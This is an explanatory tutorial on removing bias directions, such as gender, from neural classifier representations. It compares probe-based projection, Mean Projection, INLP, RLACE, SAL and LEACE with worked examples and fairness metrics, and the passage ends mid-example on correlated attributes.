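# Removing bias directions from neural classifiers, and testing whether it worked

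## What a bias direction is and what removing it should achieve

A neural classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, for example sorting photographs by the animal they show or biographies by profession. Before choosing a class, it converts the input into a list of numbers, which often encodes facts the classifier should not rely on, such as a person's gender or the scenery behind the animal. Methods for linear concept removal, also called concept erasure, find the direction in which the numbers encode such a fact and remove the variation along it. Engineers use these methods to make classifiers fairer or more reliable on new data, and researchers use them to study what a network computes.

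### A classifier that relies on gender

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict a person's occupation from an online biography. The simplest classifier, which used only which words occur in the text, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it classified correctly, so a recruiter who relied on it would start from a pool even more male than the profession. The researchers then removed first names and swapped words such as "he" and "she". This changed 5.5% of the simplest classifier's predictions and 12.2% of those from a classifier that used averaged word vectors.

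De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the gendered words from the biographies, which reduced the differences between men and women but did not eliminate them. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, a network trained to guess gender from the cleaned biographies was still right 68.2% of the time, against 50% for chance. Words like "husband" and "women" still revealed gender. So many other words correlate weakly with gender that deleting them all would leave little text, which is the reason to change the network's internal numbers instead.

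### Representation, direction and projection

The network's last layer receives a list of numbers called the representation, or embedding, of the input. We write it as a vector x, which typically has several hundred entries. The last layer is usually linear, meaning that for each class it multiplies every entry by a weight and adds up the results. It then predicts the class with the highest sum. The profession that the classifier should predict is the task label, W, and gender is the attribute, Z.

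We can test whether x contains information about gender by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts gender from x. If the probe is linear, its weights form a vector. The direction of this vector is a bias direction, and gender can be predicted from how far x extends along it.

*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) illustrates the geometry with a two-entry representation of profession and gender. Suppose the horizontal axis represents gender, with women on the left and men on the right, and the vertical axis represents evidence about the job, with surgeons above zero and nurses below. Suppose also that the last layer adds half the horizontal value to the vertical one and predicts "surgeon" if the sum is positive and "nurse" if it is negative. A woman at (−1, 0.4) then scores −0.1, so the classifier predicts "nurse". A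 man with the same professional evidence, at (1, 0.4), scores 0.9, so it predicts "surgeon".

Orthogonal projection subtracts from each point its component along the bias direction. With u as a vector of length one in that direction, the new representation is

x′ = x − (u·x)u.

Here u is (1, 0), so removing it moves every point horizontally onto the vertical axis. The man and the woman both land on (0, 0.4), so both score 0.4 and are classified as surgeons. In a real representation, the same operation removes one dimension out of hundreds. This result depends on u pointing exactly along the gender axis. If u tilts towards the profession axis, removing it also changes the evidence about the job, and Kumar and colleagues show that this can make a fair classifier unfair.

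### The assumption behind the method

Projection can only work if the network stores the attribute along one direction, or along a few that together span a linear subspace. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) traces this linear subspace hypothesis to *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), a study of word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed vector. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and computed the difference between the two vectors in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, because words have several meanings ("to man the station"), each pair carries its own associations, and word counts are noisy. But when they used principal component analysis to find the directions of greatest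 variation, one direction explained most of the variance, far more than it would among ten random vectors. They took it as the gender direction and subtracted it from words that ought to be neutral, such as names of occupations.

Removing a single direction was not enough. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that gender could still be recovered from the distances between supposedly neutral words after debiasing. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) compared removing ten hand-picked directions with removing ten directions learned from data. A linear classifier could still sort words by gender bias with 80.7% accuracy after the hand-picked directions were removed and 54.4% after the learned ones were removed. So a bias subspace may well exist but differ from the one a person would guess.

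How generally the hypothesis holds is unsettled. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form, in which networks represent every feature linearly, from a weak form, in which they represent some features linearly. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, and Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. Changing only the definition of the feature can change the result. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes told black stones from white with 62–75% accuracy, but told "my stone" from "your stone" with 99%. Even when a linear probe can separate the classes, there may be no consistent direction along which to manipulate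 the concept, as *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out. Linearity is therefore something to check in the specific model before removing an attribute.

### Why the field turned to linear removal

The main alternative was adversarial training, which does not assume linearity. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the attribute from the representation, while the encoder (everything before the last layer) is trained to perform the main task and make the adversary fail. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested this method on Twitter messages. In one experiment, the task was to predict sentiment and the attribute was the author's race, inferred from dialect and location. The adversary ended up at 49.0% accuracy, no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier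 with the adversary's architecture on the same data, and it predicted race with 56.0% accuracy. Across four combinations of task and attribute, the new classifier's accuracy ranged from 56.0% to 63.1%. Using five adversaries at once lowered its accuracy in the sentiment experiment to 54.8%, but with ten, the main task no longer trained.

An adversary's chance-level accuracy shows little more than that this one adversary failed. Holsteg and colleagues describe how many researchers then turned to the narrower, achievable aim of stopping linear classifiers from predicting the attribute. This aim, called linear guardedness, is met when no linear predictor of the attribute achieves a lower loss than the best constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this happens exactly when the mean representation is the same in every attribute group. For any convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on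 the real points is at least as high as it would be if each point sat at its group's mean. If the means are equal, all the points moved this way are identical, so no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. One can therefore verify guardedness on a given dataset by comparing group means instead of testing one adversary after another.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word embeddings, a linear classifier predicted gender with 49.3% accuracy, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) is among the papers that try to prevent nonlinear recovery too. Such recovery matters less if only a linear last layer follows the removal.

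### Four goals that are easy to confuse

Removing a bias direction may serve any of four goals. The first is to make the attribute unpredictable from the representation. The second is to stop the classifier from using the attribute, so that changing the attribute alone doesn't change the prediction. The third is to equalize error rates for men and women. The fourth is to maintain accuracy on data where the attribute and the label are no longer correlated. Papers sometimes measure one of these and draw conclusions about another, and simple cases show why such conclusions can be wrong.

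If the last layer in the two-dimensional picture gives the horizontal axis no weight, a probe can still read gender perfectly, but no prediction depends on it. We call this a clean classifier, meaning one that has not learned to use the attribute. Lee and colleagues also distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and stress that a probe tests only for the first. Representations can also pick up information that training doesn't reward. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data in their sentiment task so that race was useless as a cue, yet without an adversary, a newly trained classifier could still recover race from the representations with 64.5% accuracy.

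Unpredictability does not guarantee equal error rates either. Suppose each of 400 biographies is represented by a single number, 1 or 0, and the classifier predicts "surgeon" when the number is 1.

| Biographies | Represented as 1 | Represented as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 male surgeons | 100 | 0 |
| 100 male nurses | 0 | 100 |
| 100 female surgeons | 75 | 25 |
| 100 female nurses | 25 | 75 |

Men and women each have 100 ones and 100 zeros, so no classifier of any kind can guess gender from the number better than chance. Yet the predictions are right for every man and only 75% of the women. Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that a guarded classifier must have equal error rates on balanced data, but their proof wrongly infers that because two sums are equal, their parts are equal too. The table is a counterexample. It shows conditional leakage, which is information about the attribute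 that appears once the task label is known. For example, a surgeon represented as 0 must be a woman. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed the same risk in real data, where gender may be hidden in the dataset as a whole but recoverable among nurses.

A classifier can rely heavily on gender and still have equal error rates for men and women. For example, it might mark down women among trauma surgeons and men among paediatric surgeons, and miss the same share of each gender overall. De-Arteaga and colleagues found something similar but milder. Their network gave weight to the word "women" even in occupations with little or no difference between the genders. A classifier can also have unequal error rates without using gender. If it looks only for the word "surgery", and 90% of male surgeons and 70% of female surgeons include it in their biographies, its error rate will be 20 percentage points higher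 for women.

A classifier's accuracy can also stay the same when the correlation between gender and profession changes, even if its error rates differ by gender. Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of men and 80% of women in both professions, and the dataset is half surgeons and half nurses. Its accuracy is 85% whether 95% of the surgeons are men and 95% of the nurses are women, or both professions are evenly split by gender. A test that checks whether accuracy changes with the correlation would not detect the ten-point gap between men and women in each profession. Equal error rates and stable accuracy together don't make a classifier useful either, since a coin flip has both.

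### Measuring by group

Most of the measures first divide the data into groups. Each group contains the examples with one combination of task label and attribute value, such as female surgeons. A dataset is confounded when the attribute and label are correlated, so that each can be used to predict the other. The majority groups in such a dataset are those that follow the correlation (male surgeons, female nurses), and the minority groups are those that don't.

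Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, show that it can be low even when average accuracy is high. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds, mostly matching, so that only 56 of 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. If accuracy within each group stays fixed, overall accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy when the group proportions change, so worst-group accuracy is a lower bound for data with a different correlation.

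The positive-rate gap compares how often the classifier predicts class w in the two attribute groups, whatever the truth:

P(Ŵ = w | Z = 1) − P(Ŵ = w | Z = 0),

where Ŵ is the prediction. Demographic parity holds when this gap is zero. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) notes the drawback that it rules out a perfect classifier whenever label and attribute are correlated. If 60 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are surgeons, a classifier that makes no mistakes has a gap of 40 points. Linear guardedness comes close to demographic parity without guaranteeing it, because it equalises average scores and not decisions. Scores of 1, 1, −1, −1 for four men and 3, −1, −1, −1 for four women both average zero, but with a threshold at zero half the men pass and a quarter of the women.

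The TPR gap, where TPR is the true positive rate, looks only at people who really belong to the class:

gap(w) = P(Ŵ = w | Z = 1, W = w) − P(Ŵ = w | Z = 0, W = w).

With women as Z = 1, the surgeons above have a gap of 54.5% − 71%, or −16.5 points. A perfect classifier has no gap at all. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines the related criterion of equalized odds, under which prediction and attribute are independent once the true label is given. For a task with K classes, Ravfogel and colleagues summarise the gaps as a root mean square:

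RMS gap = √[ (1/K) · Σ gap(w)² ], summed over all classes w.

Squaring keeps gaps in favour of men from cancelling gaps in favour of women and gives large gaps more weight. Three classes with gaps of 0.3, −0.1 and 0 have an average gap of 0.07, but their root mean square is 0.18. Every class counts equally, however few people are in it, so a rare profession with a handful of women in the test set can change the result a lot.

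### Sensitive and spurious attributes

Gender in a biography and water behind a bird require the same projection, but for different reasons. Gender is a sensitive attribute, and removing it is meant to make the classifier fairer. The water is a spurious attribute, a cue that happens to work on the training data, and removing it should help the classifier generalise to data where the cue fails. Kumar and colleagues link sensitive concepts to unfairness and spurious ones to poor performance outside the training distribution.

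A classifier that recognises waterbirds more readily on water wrongs nobody, but it should still recognise them on land. Suitable tests are therefore worst-group accuracy and accuracy on a test set where the correlation is absent or reversed. When a classifier predicts professions, a gap between genders is itself the harm, even if the correlation in the world never changes and average accuracy is excellent. Suitable tests here are the gap for each profession and swaps like those De-Arteaga and colleagues made. The choice of test depends more on the aim than on the attribute. For example, Sagawa and colleagues treat gender as a spurious cue for hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where their standard network was right 94.8% of the time overall but 41.1% in the worst group.

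How to interpret a loss of accuracy also depends on the aim. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from biography representations made by the language model BERT, the RMS gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095 and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Some of the lost accuracy may come from no longer using gender, which does predict profession in this data. That loss is acceptable if the aim is fairness. But the removal may also have damaged other evidence about profession, which is unacceptable whatever the aim. These results don't show how much of the loss came from each.

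A fairness test also has to resemble the conditions in which the model will be used. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) applies closely related edits to large language models that assess job candidates. It found that models which looked fair in simple tests showed race and gender biases of up to 12% once the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture.

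## Estimating the direction and projecting it out

The projection x′ = x − (u·x)u requires a direction u. The methods in this section estimate u from representations with attribute labels, without using the task labels. The choice of u matters because removing the direction that best predicts an attribute usually doesn't hide the attribute.

### Using a probe's weights

The obvious candidate for the direction is the weight vector of a probe, a linear classifier trained to predict Z from x. One divides this vector by its length and projects it out. Researchers who work on image models call such a vector a concept activation vector (CAV), because it should point from the representations of images without some feature, such as a plaster next to a skin lesion, towards those of images with it. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) reports that most people use the weights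 of a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the two groups. The procedure requires one round of training.

Projecting out a probe's direction removes less than one would expect. An informal online experiment tried to remove gender from the language model GPT-2 this way, between the 23rd and 24th of its 48 layers. Beforehand, a probe could tell sentences about men from sentences about women with 95% accuracy. With the probe's direction removed, a newly trained probe still reached 90%, and the text that GPT-2 generated barely changed. Removing a different direction, found with an adversarial method called RLACE (described below), lowered probe accuracy to about 50% and changed the text much more, so that GPT-2 sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was appropriate. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees.

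The probe accuracies are better evidence than the changes in the text, because large changes in the text can also come from damage unrelated to gender. When the experimenter repeated the test on a smaller model, GPT-Neo-125M, removing the adversarial direction made the model's writing worse on every subject.

### Why a probe's weights point the wrong way

A probe has to separate the groups, and this often requires weights on entries that have nothing to do with the attribute. A four-point example from the appendix of *LEACE* makes this clear if the points stand for biographies. Suppose the first entry of the representation is 1 for a long biography and −1 for a short one. The second entry is the first plus 1 for a man, or minus 1 for a woman. The four biographies are then:

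- long, man: (1, 2)
- long, woman: (1, 0)
- short, man: (−1, 0)
- short, woman: (−1, −2)

The second entry alone does not identify gender, because it is 0 for both a man's short biography and a woman's long one. Subtracting the first entry from the second cancels the length and leaves 1 for men and −1 for women. The best probe therefore has weights (−1, 1), with a negative weight on length even though men and women have equally long biographies.

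Projecting out (−1, 1) moves the men to (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) and the women to (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). The old probe now gives every point a score of zero, so it no longer separates men from women. But a new probe that predicts "man" only when both entries exceed 1 is right for three of the four people.

Pahde and colleagues call an unrelated signal like length a distractor, and show two ways in which distractors turn a probe's weights away from the concept. First, if the concept varies along one axis and the distractor along another, slanted axis, the probe tilts its weights to reduce the distractor's effect. Second, the weights depend on the units of measurement. When the researchers multiplied the entry that carried the concept by 1,000, a logistic probe's weight on that entry shrank in proportion, and the weight vector turned towards the other entry.

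SVMs have a further weakness. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, point out that when an SVM can separate two groups, its direction depends only on the points at their outer edges. Moving thousands of points inside the groups would leave the direction unchanged, but it would affect how well a new classifier could separate the groups after the projection. Once the SVM's direction is removed, theory guarantees only that every linear classifier will make at least one error.

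### The difference of group means

The alternative is to compute the mean representation of each attribute group and subtract one from the other:

δ = μ₁ − μ₀,

where μ₁ is the mean for examples with Z = 1 and μ₀ the mean for those with Z = 0. Haghighatkhah and colleagues call the removal of this direction Mean Projection. It takes one pass through the data, involves no settings to tune, and gives both groups the same mean.

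In the example, the men's mean is (0, 1) and the women's is (0, −1), so δ points along the second entry. Mean Projection sets that entry to zero.

| Biography | Original | After removing the probe's direction | After removing the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, man | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) |
| Long, woman | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Short, man | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) |
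| Short, woman | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) |

In the last column each man shares a point with a woman, so no classifier of any kind can tell them apart.

Experiments on image models also favour the mean difference. Researchers can measure the true direction of a feature by adding it to an image and recording how the representation changes. Pahde and colleagues did this with timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and body parts of computer-generated birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, the mean difference was closer to the true direction than the SVM's weights were, although the SVM separated the groups better. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024) found that the mean difference had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the true direction, compared with less than 0.6 for SVMs and for ridge, lasso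 and logistic regression. This comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, because the true direction was itself an average over images. But when they compared each image separately, the mean difference often still scored twice as high as the other methods.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested Mean Projection on GloVe, a set of word embeddings, using the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. Removing one direction reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two sets apart to 50.6%. The side effects were small, as only 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words changed.

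The method's weakness is that a few outliers can shift a mean. When the means are equal, accuracy can still improve even though a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, cannot. In the previous section's example of four men and four women with the same average score, guessing "man" for every positive score is right for five of the eight people. Mean Projection can therefore perform badly when measured by the number of misclassified points, as Haghighatkhah and colleagues show with constructed data, even though it guarantees linear guardedness.

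Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose replacing each mean with a Tukey median, a central point chosen so that every plane through it leaves as many data points as possible on both sides. This guarantees that any linear classifier will make some minimum number of errors, but the minimum is small. For two groups of 7,500 words in 300 dimensions, it is 25 errors in 15,000, and no method that removes a single direction can guarantee more than a constant multiple of that in the worst case. Tukey medians also take a great deal of computation in hundreds of dimensions, so the researchers recommend Mean Projection in practice.

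### Attributes with more than two values

An attribute with several values, such as a part of speech, has several mean differences. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, handle this case with spectral attribute removal (SAL). The steps are:

1. Write each attribute label as a vector z, with one entry per value, and subtract the overall means from x and z.
2. Average the products x zᵀ over the data. The result is the cross-covariance matrix, which records how each entry of x varies with each entry of z.
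3. Apply a singular value decomposition, which sorts the directions in representation space by how strongly they covary with the attribute.
4. Project out the first k directions.

If k equals the rank of the matrix, the group means become equal and the result is linearly guarded. For a two-valued attribute written as a single number, the matrix has one column, a multiple of δ, so SAL is the same as Mean Projection.

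Shao and colleagues had to remove two directions from the GloVe embeddings. Removing one had no effect on a linear classifier, while removing two brought its accuracy to 50.2%. In theory, one should be enough. They may have needed two because their program did not centre the embeddings. With one column per gender, the first direction would then mostly follow the overall mean, and only the second would capture the difference between men and women. It is therefore worth checking that the data are centred before increasing k.

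SAL is fast and needs few labels. Computing the projection for BERT representations of biographies took 0.35 seconds, compared with 35 minutes for the iterative method described next. Shao and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on 100,000 tweets, of which only 5,000 had labels for the author's race. On the balanced version of the data, SAL left sentiment accuracy at 76%, while the iterative method reduced it to 57%.

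### Removing one probe direction after another

Ravfogel and colleagues recognised that removing a single probe direction is not enough. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats the step:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute.
2. Project the representations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which its weights give a score of zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations, and continue until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common value.

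The final projection is the product of the projections from each round, P = Pₙ…P₂P₁. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so n rounds remove n dimensions for a two-valued attribute.

In the four-biography example, the first round puts every point on a single line, and the second removes that line, leaving all four biographies at (0, 0). The two rounds remove length as well as gender, whereas Mean Projection preserved length.

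Real data need many more rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds for GloVe and 300 for BERT's representations of biographies. For the biographies, they trained each classifier on one randomly chosen profession so that the method would also remove gender differences within professions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that INLP needed 14 rounds on GloVe to match one Mean Projection. After the full 35 rounds, 43 of the 120 nearest neighbours had changed.

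Some of the extra rounds appeared to improve the word vectors, but most of the improvement came from having fewer dimensions. After 35 rounds, the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements had risen from 0.373 to 0.489. Ravfogel and colleagues suggested that gender had been distorting the similarities. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this by applying one Mean Projection and then removing 34 random directions, which produced an average correlation of 0.478. Removing 35 random directions alone produced 0.447. A control that removes the same number of random directions is an easy way to catch this kind of mistake.

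### Choosing the direction in an adversarial game

INLP looks for the direction that predicts the attribute best and then removes it. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, look directly for the projection that leaves the best possible classifier with the highest loss. They write the problem as a game,

min over θ, max over P: Σ loss(Z, θ·Px),

where θ is the weight vector of a linear classifier and P a projection that removes k dimensions. The classifier's weights change to lower the loss, and the projection changes to raise it. Unlike the adversarial training in the previous section, this game leaves the encoder alone and allows only linear moves.

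The set of projection matrices is hard to search because the average of two projections is generally not a projection. The method, called RLACE, therefore searches a larger, convex set, which contains all symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to a fixed number. It cycles through a gradient step for θ, a gradient step for P, and a correction that returns P to the allowed set. On GloVe, the final matrix was close to a true projection.

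Replacing the classifier with a linear regression gives the game an exact solution, which shows where INLP goes wrong. Suppose the data are centred, with the representations as the rows of a matrix X and the attribute values in a vector y. INLP first removes the direction of the best regression weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. But the best direction to remove is Xᵀy, the covariance between representation and attribute, which is parallel to the mean difference when the attribute has two values. The factor (XᵀX)⁻¹ makes the regression compensate for correlations between the representation's entries, as the probe did when it subtracted length.

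Shauli Ravfogel, first author on both papers, replied to the GPT-2 experiment that the gap between INLP and RLACE had been a surprise. RLACE started as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal, which turned out to be false for classification. Ravfogel added that INLP needs to remove many dimensions even on its own training data, so the problem isn't a failure to generalise to new examples.

The two methods differ greatly on BERT's representations of biographies. A linear probe predicted gender with 99.3% accuracy before removal and 99.0% after removing one INLP direction. Removing one RLACE direction instead lowered its accuracy to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. INLP had to remove about 100 directions to lower the probe's accuracy that far, which also reduced accuracy at predicting professions from 79.1% to 71.9%. Removing the single RLACE direction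 reduced it only to 78.9%.

RLACE has no exact solution for classification, so the user has to run an iterative search, choose k and check the result with newly trained probes. It also does not protect against nonlinear classifiers, which still recovered gender from GloVe with over 90% accuracy.

### What linear guardedness requires

The mean difference keeps reappearing because linear guardedness depends only on it. *LEACE* proves that linear guardedness is equivalent to equal group means, and also to every entry of x having zero covariance with the attribute. The full proof is short for a two-valued attribute. Let p be the share of examples with Z = 1, and let μ be the overall mean.

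Equal group means imply guardedness. As the previous section explained, under a convex loss a linear predictor does no better than if every point were replaced by its group's mean. When the means are equal, those replacements are identical, so the predictor can't use them to distinguish the groups.

**Guardedness implies equal means.** Use the logistic loss and start from the best constant guess, which assigns everyone the probability p. The derivative of the average loss with respect to the weights is then

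E[(p − Z)x] = pμ − pμ₁ = p(μ − μ₁).

If this gradient is not zero, a small change to the weights in the opposite direction lowers the loss, so a linear predictor beats the constant guess. Guardedness therefore requires μ₁ = μ, which implies μ₀ = μ.

**Equal means are the same as zero covariance.** The covariance between x and Z is

E[Zx] − pμ = p(μ₁ − μ) = p(1 − p)δ.

Since p(1 − p) is positive, the covariance is zero exactly when δ is.

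If a removal method replaces x with Px + b, the representation's covariance with Z becomes p(1 − p)Pδ, so the new representation is guarded if and only if Pδ = 0. Mean Projection meets this condition by construction. A single probe projection satisfies Pw = 0 for the probe's weight vector w, so it meets the condition only if w and δ are parallel. INLP reaches exact guardedness once δ is a linear combination of the directions it has removed, which can take many rounds.

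The proof applies to the distribution used to compute the means. In new data, the sample means will differ slightly even after a perfect removal. The 2022 definition in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* allows for this by counting a representation as guarded if the chosen family of classifiers can extract less than a small amount ε of information about the attribute.

### LEACE: the smallest edit that works

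Many matrices satisfy Pδ = 0, including the one that sends every point to zero. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) selects the one that moves the points least, measured by the average squared distance between x and x′. The formula is

x′ = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

Here W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of x, and W⁺ reverses it (as a pseudoinverse, if some directions have no variance). Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that covary with the attribute after whitening. The calculation has three steps:

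1. **Whiten.** Subtract the mean and multiply by W. All directions now have the same variance, and no two entries are correlated.
2. **Project.** Use Q to isolate the part of each whitened point that covaries with the attribute.
3. **Unwhiten.** Convert this part back to the original coordinates with W⁺ and subtract it from x.

For a two-valued attribute and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

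x′ = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)] δ, with w = Σ⁻¹δ.

The vector w points in the same direction as the weights of a least-squares probe. Those weights determine how far each point should move along the mean difference.

In the four-biography example, w is proportional to (−1, 1) and δ to (0, 1). LEACE subtracts 1 from the second entry of each man's biography and adds 1 to the second entry of each woman's. Both long biographies become (1, 1) and both short ones become (−1, −1). The second entry no longer depends on gender but still depends on length, whereas Mean Projection set it to zero. The average squared distance between the original and edited biographies is 1 for LEACE, 2 for Mean Projection and 3 for two rounds of INLP.

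Such a projection is called oblique because it doesn't meet its target plane at a right angle. Guardedness only requires that the projection collapse the direction δ, so LEACE chooses a plane that lies closer to the data. This makes up for not moving each point to the nearest point on that plane, which would require a right angle. If the data are already centred and white, tilting the plane gains nothing. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that projecting out the mean difference is then exactly LEACE.

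LEACE's advantage over INLP is greatest for attributes with many values. *LEACE* reports a test in which both methods were used to remove part of speech, which had 18 categories, from single layers of BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had reduced the rank of the representation by 360, almost half of BERT's 768 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing the most common one. LEACE reduced the rank by only 17, which is enough because 18 group means can differ from the overall mean in at most 17 independent directions. On the biographies, LEACE was about a hundred times faster than RLACE.

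The gap between LEACE and SAL can also be large. In the LEACE paper, removing part-of-speech information at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL. Removing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect. A predictor that uses only word frequencies has a loss of 2.90, so SAL seems to have removed much more than part-of-speech information.

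One practical weakness of LEACE is that its oblique projection can lengthen a centred vector, which an orthogonal projection never does. At some layers of some language models, the vectors grew until the computation failed. The remedy is to mix LEACE's matrix with SAL's in a proportion that keeps the total variance from growing. The mixture still guards the attribute, because if two matrices send δ to zero, so does any weighted average of them.

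The other weakness is the covariance matrix. For a representation with 768 entries, it has 295,296 distinct values, compared with 768 for the mean difference, and many of the estimates will be poor if the sample is small. Unlabelled examples from the same source can help, because the covariance matrix does not depend on the attribute labels.

### Using the attribute label at run time

Once fitted, all these methods apply the same formula to every input. If the attribute of each new input is known, an even smaller edit is possible. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* gives the formula, which for a two-valued attribute is

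x′ = x + (p − Z)δ.

If the two groups are the same size, this shifts everyone with Z = 1 by half the mean difference in one direction and everyone else by the same amount in the opposite direction.

The drawback is that the shift itself carries information about the attribute. Suppose the representation is a single number that is 1 for 60% of men and 40% of women, and 0 for the rest. The best possible guess about gender is right 60% of the time. The mean difference is 0.2, so the method subtracts 0.1 for men and adds 0.1 for women. Both groups now have a mean of 0.5, but every man is at −0.1 or 0.9 and every woman is at 0.1 or 1.1, so a nonlinear classifier can identify everyone's gender. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that neural networks trained on data shifted this way often predicted the attribute better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI recommends this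 variant mainly for studying a frozen model, whose later layers cannot learn to use the information the shift adds.

### Choosing a method

For a classifier whose last layer is linear, LEACE is the best default among these methods. It guarantees linear guardedness with the smallest edit possible for a fixed affine map, and it doesn't require choosing how many directions to remove. Mean Projection, or SAL for an attribute with several values, is the better choice if there are too few examples to estimate the covariance matrix, or if longer vectors could disrupt later layers. Both run in seconds, so it is easy to try them alongside LEACE and compare accuracy on the main task.

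RLACE is worth the extra effort when the group means are equal but a newly trained linear probe still predicts the attribute more accurately than a constant guess. That pattern suggests outliers or skewed groups, which RLACE can take into account because it uses a classifier's loss on all the points. INLP is mainly useful for reproducing earlier studies. A single CAV from an SVM or a logistic probe is suited to detecting an attribute but not to removing it. Someone with an existing CAV pipeline can replace the classifier's weights with the mean difference and leave the rest unchanged.

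Each of these methods can be checked by comparing the group means on held-out examples, then training a new linear probe on the edited representations. If nonlinear layers follow the edit, the test should also include a nonlinear probe, because none of these methods guarantees protection against one. Newer methods may offer more protection. According to d_model's *Discovering concept editing algorithms with LLM agents*, AI agents have invented erasure algorithms that work better than LEACE against nonlinear probes, with equally small edits.

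None of these checks tests whether δ contains only the attribute. If most of the surgeons in the data are men, the difference between the average man and the average woman is partly a difference between surgeons and nurses, so every method in this section will also remove some information about occupation.

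## What goes wrong when the attribute and the label are correlated

Removing gender information also removes some information about occupation, and the amount lost depends on how strongly the two are correlated. A two-entry representation is enough to work this out.

### A worked example

Suppose half the people in a dataset are surgeons (W = 1) and half are nurses (W = −1), and half are men (Z = 1) and half are women (Z = −1). W and Z agree in 90% of cases. The majority groups, male surgeons and female nurses, therefore make up 45% of the data each, and female surgeons and male nurses 5% each. The network stores profession in one entry and gender in the other:

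x₁ = W + noise, x₂ = Z + noise.

The noise in each entry is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Deleting x₂ would remove gender from this representation, and a classifier that used only x₁ would be right 97.7% of the time in every group.

The methods in the previous section don't delete x₂, because they estimate the direction from the gender labels alone. The covariance between x and Z is (0.8, 1). The 1 comes from the gender entry. The 0.8 arises because 90% of the men are surgeons, which puts the average man at 0.8 on the profession entry and the average woman at −0.8. The mean difference, δ = (1.6, 2), therefore points 39 degrees away from the gender axis. Linear guardedness requires a projection that collapses δ, and in two dimensions every such projection leaves the same single number, up to scale:

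s = x₁ − 0.8x₂.

On average, s is 0.2 for male surgeons, −1.8 for male nurses, 1.8 for female surgeons and −0.2 for female nurses. The overall mean is zero for both men and women, so the representation is perfectly guarded. But the average male surgeon and the average female nurse are now only 0.4 apart, while the noise in s has a standard deviation of 0.64.

The table compares three linear classifiers of profession. Least squares sets the weights in the first and last rows.

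| Classifier | Majority groups | Minority groups | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both entries, before erasure | 99.4% | 89.9% | 98.5% |
| Profession entry alone | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| After erasure | 62.3% | 99.8% | 66.0% |

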